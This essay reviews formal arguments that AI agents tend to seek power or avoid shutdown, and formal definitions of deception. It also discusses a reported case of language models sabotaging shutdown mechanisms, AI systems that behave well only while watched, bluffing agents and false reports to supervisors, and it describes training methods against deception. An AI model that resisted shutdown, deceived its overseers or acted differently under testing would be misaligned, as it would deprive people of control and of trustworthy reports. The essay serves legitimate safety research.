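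The result that "most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown" does not by itself show that the systems companies train will resist being switched off to gain control over people. That conclusion also requires that the companies' reward functions resemble randomly shuffled ones, that training produces something close to an optimal policy, and that the system avoids shutdown in ways that take power from people. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI, claims that goals such as resisting shutdown "inevitably emerge", whereas Bostrom had claimed only that many agents would probably pursue such goals.

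### Decision-makers that can be redirected

Trained systems rarely follow optimal policies, so the theorems didn't apply to them directly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) noticed that the swapping argument needs only a decision-maker whose choice changes when an input, such as its reward function, changes, so the decision-maker doesn't have to be optimal.

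Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision-maker is *retargetable* from A to B if some shuffling of its input turns every case where it favours A into a case where it favours B. Suppose *n* different shufflings do this, no two of them turn cases favouring A into the same input, and every shuffled input is one the decision-maker could receive. Then in every orbit (a set of inputs that are shufflings of one another), the decision-maker favours B on at least *n* times as many inputs as it favours A.

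In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die to the ghost, end the game with a cherry or end it with an apple, and these endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is best in two of the six orders. Swapping the utility of dying with that of the cherry or the apple in each of these two orders gives four different orders in which surviving is best. The player is therefore retargetable with *n* = 2, and surviving is best in twice as many orders as dying.

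Other decision rules give similar results. A player who picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three, whatever the utilities. A player who reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1 survives on five of the six inputs. Turner has also found similar results for agents that settle for anything good enough and agents that aim for the lowest utility. A player who always chooses death isn't retargetable, because no input changes that choice.

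A policy can "seek" power in this sense without having a goal. The random player has no goal, and it survives two times in three only because the programmer listed two ways of surviving. If the cherry and the apple counted as one ending, it would survive half the time.

A retargetable decision-maker may also tend towards death. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every action except down is fatal. A decision-maker that has a reward for each *action* will tend, by four to one, to choose a fatal action, but one that has a reward for each *outcome* will tend to go down, because staying alive leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli therefore find retargetability over actions less concerning than over final outcomes.

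They then apply the idea to training. A training algorithm takes a reward function and produces a policy, so the algorithm can be retargetable even though a finished policy has no reward function to change. A 2015 algorithm called DQN couldn't learn to leave the game's first room whichever items people rewarded, so it wasn't retargetable away from that room. An algorithm that explored further could find a sword in another room. If its trained policy stayed in the first room because a key there earned more reward, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would produce a policy that leaves.

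Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since people value algorithms they can direct at many different tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. In their view, the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect only because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour. They offer this as a theory of future systems and don't claim to prove anything about any particular one. The results wouldn't be worrying if an AI system shared human interests, or if its decisions weren't retargetable.

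This removes the assumption that agents are optimal, but it still counts every shuffling of a reward function equally. A developer who trains one system with one carefully chosen reward function can't use the theorem to determine whether that function is in the majority that favors seeking power.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for the designer's choice of reward function. They assume that an agent learns some goal during training, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

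One example is CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose a trained agent finds itself in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Its behaviour in training is consistent with any assignment of rewards to the states it hasn't visited, so one can shuffle those rewards and stay within the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar show that most of the shuffled goals avoid shutdown, in three steps:

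1. The agent visits the shutdown state once and collects its reward once, but it can collect the reward for some other places again and again. Suppose shutdown is worth 30, staying in a workshop is worth 2 per step, and the discount rate γ is 0.9. Shutting down is then worth 30 and the workshop is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the agent shuts down. (Both figures leave out one step of discounting, which affects them equally.)
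2. Swap the two rewards. Shutting down is now worth 2 and the workshop is worth 300, so the agent carries on.
3. If there are *n* such places, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* shuffled versions that don't, and no two goals share a version. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore avoid shutdown.

With nine such places, the figure is 90 per cent. A place counts only if the agent is patient enough to expect more than one discounted visit to it. A room where the agent can stay counts only if it is one step away when γ is 0.5, but it can be up to 22 steps away when γ is 0.9.

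This answers part of the objection about designers, because the shuffling no longer changes anything that training settled. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and CoinRun is some evidence against this. The agent that ignored the coin ran to the end of the level, a simple extension of what it had done in training. If its rewards for unfamiliar states had been random, it might have headed for an arbitrary spot instead.

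They list further assumptions they would like others to relax. One is that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. A household robot in an unfamiliar house would often violate this assumption because it could go home, where training has already shaped its goals.

Another assumption is that rewards are never negative. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, continuing never lowers the agent's total reward. If 2 is subtracted from every reward, each step gives the agent -1 or less, while shutting down gives it -2 at worst, and only once. Shutting down is then best for every goal, provided γ is above one half and shutdown is the only way to stop. In the eight-room building, an agent in the dead end goes on collecting the reward for being there, so subtracting 2 from every reward would not change which policy is best. The two models differ in whether rewards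 stop at shutdown, and a theorem about shutdown depends on which model a designer has in mind.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner's view of the theorems changed after he published them. In 2022 he argued that reward is not the optimization target. Reward changes a network's weights during training, and so changes how it behaves in new situations, but this doesn't ensure that the network will try to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli make this point in a footnote and say they use "reward function" somewhat loosely for a trained agent's goals.

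Turner has since written that the original paper makes the mistake "super strongly" and that its sequel makes it to a lesser degree. He added disclaimers to the original and now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He no longer assumes that a system trained on a reward function can be treated as one that pursues it, but the theorems themselves were not in question.

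He is still proud of the first paper within its scope, and he thinks the second might apply to realistic agents and training. He also believes the results show the default incentives of decision-makers that "care about things", for example by choosing plans according to how many diamonds they produce. The definitions of an agent led to different answers about whether trained networks make decisions this way.

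### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad asks what the theorems contribute to a particular argument, the one that Joseph Carlsmith gave in 2021 for expecting an existential catastrophe from AI. Carlsmith claims that by 2070:

- it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents;
- there will be strong incentives to build them;
- it will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use;
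- some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways;
- this will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and
- that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Power is useful for many goals, which supports the claims about the difficulty of alignment and about seeking power. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument depends on this last claim. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares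 about other people, fairness and the law.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the theorems, and they aren't equally strong.

**Premise shifting.** The theorems are mostly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not disempowering anybody. A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), adds that avoiding shutdown enters the argument at the wrong point. It would answer the objection that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take control, but it gives no reason to expect a system to try. This seems right about Carlsmith's argument. A developer would still want to know if a system was going to resist shutdown, whatever its other goals.

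The "wise fool" challenge is that the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity using simple tools from reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate for human thought. This challenge looks weaker, because an optimal policy is by definition the best possible behaviour for a reward function, however sophisticated that behaviour has to be, and Turner and Tadepalli don't assume reinforcement learning.

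The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems, so they show at most that designers should use some judgment.

A threat matters less if it has an easy fix. Thorstad's is to replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If a Dreamland of 97 rooms replaced the dead end in the eight-room building, a very patient agent would do best to go there in at least 96 per cent of shufflings, compared with at most a quarter for the dead end.

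Defenders of the theorems can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the threat has a simple solution. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would treat the 97 rooms as one because they are all alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but thinks it abandons the method of counting states. That doesn't quite follow, because a defender could count only outcomes that really differ, and say that the world outside contains many of these while shutdown is just one. But the count then depends on a judgment about which differences an agent would care about, as it did for Pac-Man's identical last screens.

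Many of the theorems are about agents without much moral understanding or motivation. The models allow agents that care about people keeping control, since a reward function can include a large penalty for states in which people have lost it. But shuffling the rewards among states assigns that penalty to an arbitrary state.

The 2026 paper also objects to the shuffling itself, which Thorstad calls motivationally inert. He imagines an agent in the building that wants to shut down because it values the dead end at 3 and the other seven states at 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1. For a very patient agent, shutdown is strictly best in only 321 of the 1,680 different shufflings of these values. But the agent acts on its own values, so the shufflings matter only if it could easily have had one of the shuffled versions instead.

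Thorstad denies that counting the ways an agent's values could be shuffled among its options shows how the agent is likely to behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shufflings in which he does something terrible, but doesn't make him any likelier to do it. Likewise, he argues, an intelligent agent with reasonably good training would need no more luck than he did to have acceptable values.

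How much this proves depends on how closely training an AI system resembles raising a child. CoinRun provides some evidence for each side. Training left the agent with the wrong goal, although its designers thought they had specified the right one. But the wrong goal was similar to the right one, not an arbitrary permutation of it.

### Biases without guarantees

Other philosophers have asked what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving their current desires and towards options that leave them more choices later. These tendencies hold across random agents and are not guaranteed for any one of them.

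The bias towards having more choices later resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow doesn't think it is a bias towards power over people. In Thorstad's account of the argument, disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goals. It uses instrumental convergence only as supporting evidence and concedes that the size of these biases is an open question.

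Some objections go further. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove one of Gallow's biases. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the claim that power promotes many goals needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. It argues that neither accounts based on probability nor accounts based on fit support the dangerous version of the thesis.

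### Arguments that need no theorem

Carlsmith could accept all these objections to the theorems without changing his argument, because it doesn't depend on counting reward functions. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so an agent with bad objectives will generally have some incentive to gain it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise argues informally that many goals give reasons to seek power, that training would reinforce goals of this kind, and that misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. The theorems are relevant almost exclusively to the first of these three claims.

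Thorstad treats this informal case separately and rejects it too. He grants that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But the argument works only if AI systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs disempowerment. He thinks the usual examples of training gone wrong, such as an agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened, come from systems too simple to support that claim.

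He offers a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence about more capable systems. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

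The exchange is weak evidence because it shows that GPT-4o understands why the plan is wrong, which people on both sides would now expect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* predicts that a misaligned system seeking power would behave as people prefer while it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. Such a system would have given the same answer. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system that understands human values will act on them when it no longer expects a penalty.

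### When a random agent must prefer more power

Tarsney asks how much of the original claim holds without the theorems' special assumptions, such as discounted rewards. He considers "random agents", which maximise expected utility and whose utility functions are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no possibility and almost never produces complete indifference. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. He compares pairs of positions in four ways.

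| What the stronger position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, and some others | More likely to choose the stronger position |
| The same, with room to shift the probabilities of each of those lotteries a little in any direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, and some others | At least as likely to choose it |
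| The same, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | More likely to choose it |

Relabelling means exchanging some outcomes for others, much as shuffling does in an orbit.

Gallow has warned that if we define power as, for instance, the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is useful by definition and the claim that it is useful becomes uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that agents will take risks to gain power. For example, suppose an agent values tea at 1 and coffee at 0.5, and a coin toss would otherwise decide which one it gets. The agent would accept up to a 25 per cent risk of getting nothing in exchange for being able to choose.

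He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will do. His example has four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto an outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that values only one outcome, at 1, expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Which position is more useful therefore depends on how easy the agent is to please.

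He therefore finds only a grain of truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He thinks the claim may predict little in a world like today's, where seeking more power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power. He adds that exact probabilities hardly matter for safety, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying enough.

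But Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and he doesn't defend the claim that alignment is difficult. He also observes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever any other suggested, all of them have absolute power over the toppings. These results therefore support Goal Pursuit for some choices, but they don't prove Thorstad's catastrophic version.

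### What tests of language models count as power

Researchers who test language models for power-seeking usually measure something simpler than POWER, such as whether a model tries to stay switched on. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* cites a 2025 result from Palisade Research, in which models sabotaged mechanisms meant to shut them down, as a real-world confirmation of instrumental convergence. Sabotage does seek more POWER than accepting shutdown if shutdown is a single dead end and many other states remain reachable. But instrumental convergence is a thesis about what would help with most goals, and a model might sabotage a shutdown because it wants to keep running, because it has been told to finish a task, or because it is repeating a pattern from its training.

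Another candidate is collecting useful objects. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up a useless key. An evaluator who counted resources would record this as a small gain in power, but the model's POWER could fall. Suppose the grid has 30 open squares, the model can't put the key down, and each square has two independent rewards, one for being there with the key and one for being there without it, all drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Before picking up the key, a very patient agent can end up in any of 60 situations, so its POWER is 60/61, or about 0.984. Afterwards it can reach only 30, and its POWER is 30/31, or about 0.968. If reward depends only on the square, picking up the key doesn't change POWER.

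None of these tests computes POWER. Computing it would be easy for a small grid, since the states and moves are known, though the evaluator would have to decide whether holding a key is an outcome in its own right. For a model with internet access, nobody could list the states.

An evaluator could still test the formal claim and the everyday one separately, without calculating POWER, by using the cleaning robot's 24 arrangements. The evaluator would assign 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to shutting down and three other endings, tell a model the points for each, and repeat the test for every arrangement. A model that only maximized points would avoid shutdown in 18 arrangements, which is the kind of majority described by theorems like Turner and colleagues', and would shut down in the other six. A model that avoided shutdown in all 24 would be giving up points to stay on, which would be evidence that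 it sought to stay on in the ordinary sense of the word. The test would work only if the model made the same choices whether or not it suspected that it was being tested.

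## Deception defined by belief and intention

Many people would call a model deceptive if it accepted shutdown during a safety test only because it suspected somebody was watching. Whether they would be right depends on what deception involves, which philosophers were debating before they considered machines.

### What philosophers mean by deceiving

In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Edwin Mahon finds the dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad. Under this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. Steffi also deceives Paul if she tells him about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he expects a talk on C. S. Lewis.

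Under the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause somebody to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Steffi doesn't deceive Paul, because she never meant to mislead him. Someone who passes on a falsehood she sincerely believes doesn't deceive anyone either. A person can lie without deceiving anyone, because deception requires that somebody come to hold the false belief. People can also deceive without words, as when a man packs a bag as though he were going on holiday in order to catch a thief.

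Philosophers have since adjusted almost every part of this definition. Bas van Fraassen considers a case in which Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, though it is dangerous. To cover such cases, Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, rather than believe it is false. Mahon's own definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief through evidence. Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he makes him believe in vampires by operating on his brain, but he does if he convinces him by writing a book about vampires for him to read.

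In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and T. D. Feehan defined deception much more broadly. They included causing somebody to lose a true belief, letting somebody keep a false one, and even deceiving by accident. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional, though writers on AI often cite this literature as though they all agreed that it must. Mahon reports that many philosophers do require intention and use "mislead" for the accidental cases, but Chisholm and Feehan are among those who don't.

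### Logics that had already disagreed

Computer scientists met the same questions when they tried to define deception in modal logic, which adds symbols for notions such as "agent *i* believes *p*" to ordinary logic. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) reviews this work and lists requirements from the philosophical literature. A deceiver must disbelieve the claim (or at least not believe it), intend a particular person to believe it, provide evidence for it, and succeed. The definition should also allow for deception without any statement.

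He then checked the definitions proposed by Firozabadi and colleagues (1998), Meggle (2000), Jones and Firozabadi (2001), O'Neill (2003), Sakama and colleagues (2010), and Sakama and Caminada (2010), and found that none met every requirement.

| Definition | Must the deception succeed? | Must the deceiver intend it? | Other faults that Heidenreich finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firozabadi and colleagues | In two of four versions | No | Requires no evidence |
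| Meggle | Yes | Yes | Covers only statements |
| Jones and Firozabadi | Yes | No | None |
| O'Neill | Yes | Yes | Requires no evidence |
| Sakama and colleagues | No | Yes | Covers only statements that the deceiver believes |
| Sakama and Caminada | Yes | Optional | Requires no evidence |

O'Neill's formula is the shortest of those that require both intention and success:

I*ᵢ*B*ⱼp* ∧ B*ᵢ*¬*p* ∧ B*ⱼp*.

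Under one definition, *i* deceives *j* about *p* when *i* intends *j* to believe *p*, *i* believes that *p* is false, and *j* believes *p*. One of the four formulas of Firozabadi and colleagues is ¬B*ᵢp* ∧ E*ᵢ*B*ⱼp*, which means that *i* doesn't believe *p* and brings it about that *j* does.

Heidenreich uses an estate agent showing a customer round a flat as his running example, and two incidents of this kind separate the formulas. Suppose the agent knows that the wooden floor is poor and remarks, truthfully, that it shines, hoping the customer will think it is good. The customer turns out to be a carpenter and isn't fooled. Sakama and colleagues would count this as deception, and O'Neill would not, because it failed. Now suppose the agent wears an expensive suit because he likes it, and the customer concludes that he has years of experience, which he knows he hasn't. The formula of Firozabadi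 and colleagues counts this as deception, and O'Neill's doesn't, because the agent didn't intend it. (Sakama later reused his group's formula as a definition of a half-truth, which fits the remark about the floor better.)

These logics treat "intends" as a basic symbol, so they give no way to find out whether a particular program intends anything. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) criticize such frameworks in general for this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, and add that the frameworks don't combine easily with systems that learn from data.

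### Three conditions in a causal game

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt offered a definition for such systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). It applies to causal games, which are influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

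- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false; and
- S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention both have behavioural definitions. An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if the outcome is a sufficient reason for its choice of policy, meaning that if the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would be just as willing to follow some other policy.

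Applying either definition involves working out how a system would adapt to changed circumstances, so Sahbane and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, which is based on adaptation. The disagreement about whether a frozen language model is an agent therefore also affects whether it can be said to deceive. Anyone who thinks it can't adapt its policy has to conclude that it can't deceive in this sense, whatever it writes.

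### Bluffing in a war game

In the main example, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is, but the target doesn't. The signaller either defends its position or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

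Suppose the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. Neither can gain by changing only its own policy. If a weak signaller retreated, the target would attack and the signaller would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2. The target would do worse by attacking a defending signaller, because leaving it alone is the right choice nine times in ten.

An honest signaller would defend only when strong. The payoffs show what the bluff is for:

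| Signaller's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the target were certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

When the signaller is weak, all three conditions for deception hold. First, the signaller intentionally causes the target to hold back. It bluffs because bluffing is worth 2.9 and honesty 2.8, but if nothing could make the target attack, honesty would be worth 3.0 and the signaller would prefer it. Second, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, since it holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. Third, the signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended whatever it had observed about its strength.

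### What the players believe

These conditions are attractive for studying machines because an observer can check them without looking inside either player. But inferring belief from behaviour has some odd results, two of which appear in the war game.

The weak signaller has observed its own strength, and most people would say it knows it is weak. But it defends whether it is weak or strong, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength. The 2023 definition still counts the bluff as deception only because, like Carson's version, it requires the signaller not to believe that it is strong. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to believe that the proposition is false, so combined with a behavioural test of belief, it would not count the bluff as deception.

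The target's belief is odd too. In this equilibrium, the target knows that every signaller defends, so it correctly gives a defending signaller a 10 per cent chance of being weak. If belief is a degree of confidence, one could say that the target holds no false belief and merely loses a good bet one time in ten, like a poker player who folds knowing that her opponent bluffs with one hand in ten. The behavioural test treats the target's 90 per cent confidence as a plain belief that the signaller is strong. It would do the same if only 60 per cent of signallers were strong, since the target would still hold back.

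The two views lead to different remedies. If deception means misleading people about the odds, publishing how often signallers bluff could prevent it. But the target in the war game already knows that figure, and only finding out whether this particular signaller is weak would help.

### Intending one outcome and causing another

Ward and colleagues distinguish the outcomes an agent intends from side effects, even ones it foresees. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If somebody else were certain to destroy the car, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect intent would also cover the car, because it includes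 side effects that the person was almost certain would follow.

The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Each benefit is worth 3 to her and the gift costs 5, so she gains 4 by giving, but no benefit would be enough alone. If one benefit were guaranteed even if she didn't give, keeping her money would be worth 3, which is still less than 4, so by the simple test she intends none of them. If two were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 6. Under the full definition, an agent therefore intends an outcome if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make some alternative at least as good, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a pair. She doesn't intend to receive the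 charity's newsletter, because removing it from a set never changes the result.

The same idea applies to situations. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given situation if there is a set of outcomes *Y* that includes it, and for each outcome in *Y* a set of situations *W*, with the given situation among those for the outcome in question, such that

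expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when *Y* is guaranteed in *W*,

and no smaller *Y* or *W* would do. "Guaranteed" means fixed at the value that π would have produced.

In the war game, *Y* contains only the target's decision. Guaranteeing that the target holds back when the signaller is weak is enough to raise the honest policy's payoff to 3.0, so *W* excludes the rounds when the signaller is strong. The signaller that always defends therefore intends the target to hold back in the rounds when the signaller is weak, but not in the others. This seems right, since an honest signaller would also defend when strong.

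Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what it believes about the consequences of its actions. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The outcome must also lie on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility, which is also the graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive. Intention therefore covers means as well as ends. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and if it has to prevent somebody from switching it off on the way, it intends that too.

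### The viewer who fell asleep

The 2024 definition builds on an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They also test whether some alternative would be as good if certain outcomes were fixed, but they let the modeller choose which alternatives to consider, and that choice affects the result.

In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend instead of one that pays the same and would please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2, and working at −1. If we compare his choice with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because he would stay at home only if both were guaranteed anyway. If we compare it with taking the other job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend,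 because he would earn the money either way.

The war game is just as sensitive to the choice of alternative. Suppose the only alternative is always to retreat. Even if the target were certain not to attack, retreating would be worth only 2.1 on average, because a strong signaller prefers to defend. Defending is worth 2.9, so the signaller would go on defending and wouldn't count as intending the target's decision. Two analysts could therefore accept the same definition of deception and disagree about whether the bluff is deceptive, because one compared it with honest signalling and the other with always retreating.

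Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending to *affect* something from intending to *bring about* a particular result. A doctor who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the doctor didn't intend the death, because under their definition an agent intends to bring about only the result that is best for it among those it considers possible.

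Ward and colleagues object to this last step with the example of a recommender system that is rewarded when the user watches. The system shows addictive content, and the user watches it. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app still running, which brings an even higher reward, but the system can't cause this. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends only for the user to be asleep with the app on, because that is the best possible outcome. Under the 2024 definition, the system intends the user to watch while awake, but doesn't intend the app to keep running while the user sleeps, because that would have happened whatever it recommended.

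The difference could affect whether an agent is judged to have deceived. Suppose a storm in a few rounds of the war game makes the target go home for good, whatever the signaller does, and this is worth 5 to the signaller instead of 2. Under the 2018 definition, the bluffing signaller then intends only that the target go home. An investigator who had to show that it intended the target to hold back would fail, even though the bluff is the same. Under the 2024 definition, the signaller still intends the target to hold back when it is weak. The two definitions give the same result again if the investigator only has to show that the signaller intended to affect the target's decision.

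Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipated the problem. They say it is strange to claim that someone who buys a lottery ticket *intends* to win the jackpot, and they suggest "hopes" instead when the result is uncertain. They think it may make sense to count every reasonably good result as hoped for.

They also show that intention depends on which variables the model contains. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway tram onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death.

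### Aiming at a decision instead of a belief

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to intend the target's false belief, while the 2023 definition requires the signaller to intend the target's decision, because the causal game has no variable for a belief. The difference usually doesn't matter, since the signaller gets the decision it wants by causing the false belief, but sometimes it does.

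The definition doesn't count an ordinary side effect as deception. Suppose a cleaning robot leaves the lights on at night because its camera needs them. A burglar sees the lights, wrongly concludes that somebody is in the building, and stays away. The robot would still leave the lights on if something else were certain to keep the burglar away, so it didn't intend his decision and didn't deceive him.

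Cases are harder to judge when someone intends another person's decision but causes the false belief behind it only as a side effect. A park ranger puts a low fence across a path because workers have just painted the bridge beyond it. She assumes the fence will physically block hikers. They could easily step over it, but they take it as a sign that the bridge is unsafe and choose another route. She intended their decision, their belief is false, and she doesn't share it, so under the 2023 definition she deceives them. Under the traditional definition she doesn't, because she never meant them to think the bridge was unsafe.

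An experiment could distinguish this ranger from one who wanted to frighten people. If all the hikers learned that the bridge was sound, a ranger who relied on frightening them would have no reason to put up the fence, but this one would still put it up. A safety team that wanted to know whether a system works by spreading false beliefs would therefore have to change what the targets know. Guaranteeing the targets' decision would not distinguish the two rangers, because neither would then put up the fence.

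The traditional definition counts some cases as deception that the 2023 definition excludes because the target makes no relevant decision. If a man on a train falsely tells a stranger that he is a surgeon, and she is impressed but does nothing differently, he has deceived her under the traditional definition. Under the 2023 definition he has not, because she makes no decision that he could have intended to cause. By the behavioural test, she also has no belief about his profession. This could matter if an AI system gave its supervisor a false account of its work and the supervisor only filed it. An analyst would miss the deception unless the model included decisions that somebody might later base on the file.

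The definition requires that the signaller not believe the proposition, which excludes sincere mistakes. Suppose an honest signaller in the war game reads its strength from a gauge, and the gauge wrongly shows that it is strong. The signaller defends, and the target holds back, wrongly believing that the signaller is strong. But the signaller would have retreated if the gauge had shown weakness, so it believes that it is strong and isn't deceiving the target. The target loses as much as it would have from a bluff, but fixing the gauge would prevent this mistake and wouldn't stop a signaller that bluffs.

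### Training a signaller not to bluff

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition in a training method. They trained a signaller with a minimal form of reinforcement learning in two small games, while the target followed a fixed policy. One was the war game. In the other, the target guesses whether a hidden number is 0, 1 or 2. The signaller sees the number and sends the target a report of it, which may be false. Normally the signaller gains when the target guesses right, but in one round in ten it can gain more if the target guesses the next number up (0 if the hidden number is 2). Since a signaller that lies only in those rounds is truthful nine times in ten, the target does best to follow its reports.

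They compared three ways of training:

| Training | War game | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | Learns to deceive, with the highest reward | Learns to deceive, with the highest reward |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest, with the highest reward an honest policy can get | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Honest, with the highest reward an honest policy can get | Honest, with the highest reward an honest policy can get |

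*Path-specific objectives* remove the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training, so the signaller never learns to choose actions for their effect on the target. In the war game, the only reward left is for doing what suits its strength, so the signaller becomes honest, which lowers its average reward by 0.1 per round under the payoffs above. In the guessing game, the signaller's whole reward comes through the target's decision, so without the arrow every policy is equally good and it has nothing to learn. The method prevents a system from teaching or persuading people as well as from deceiving them.

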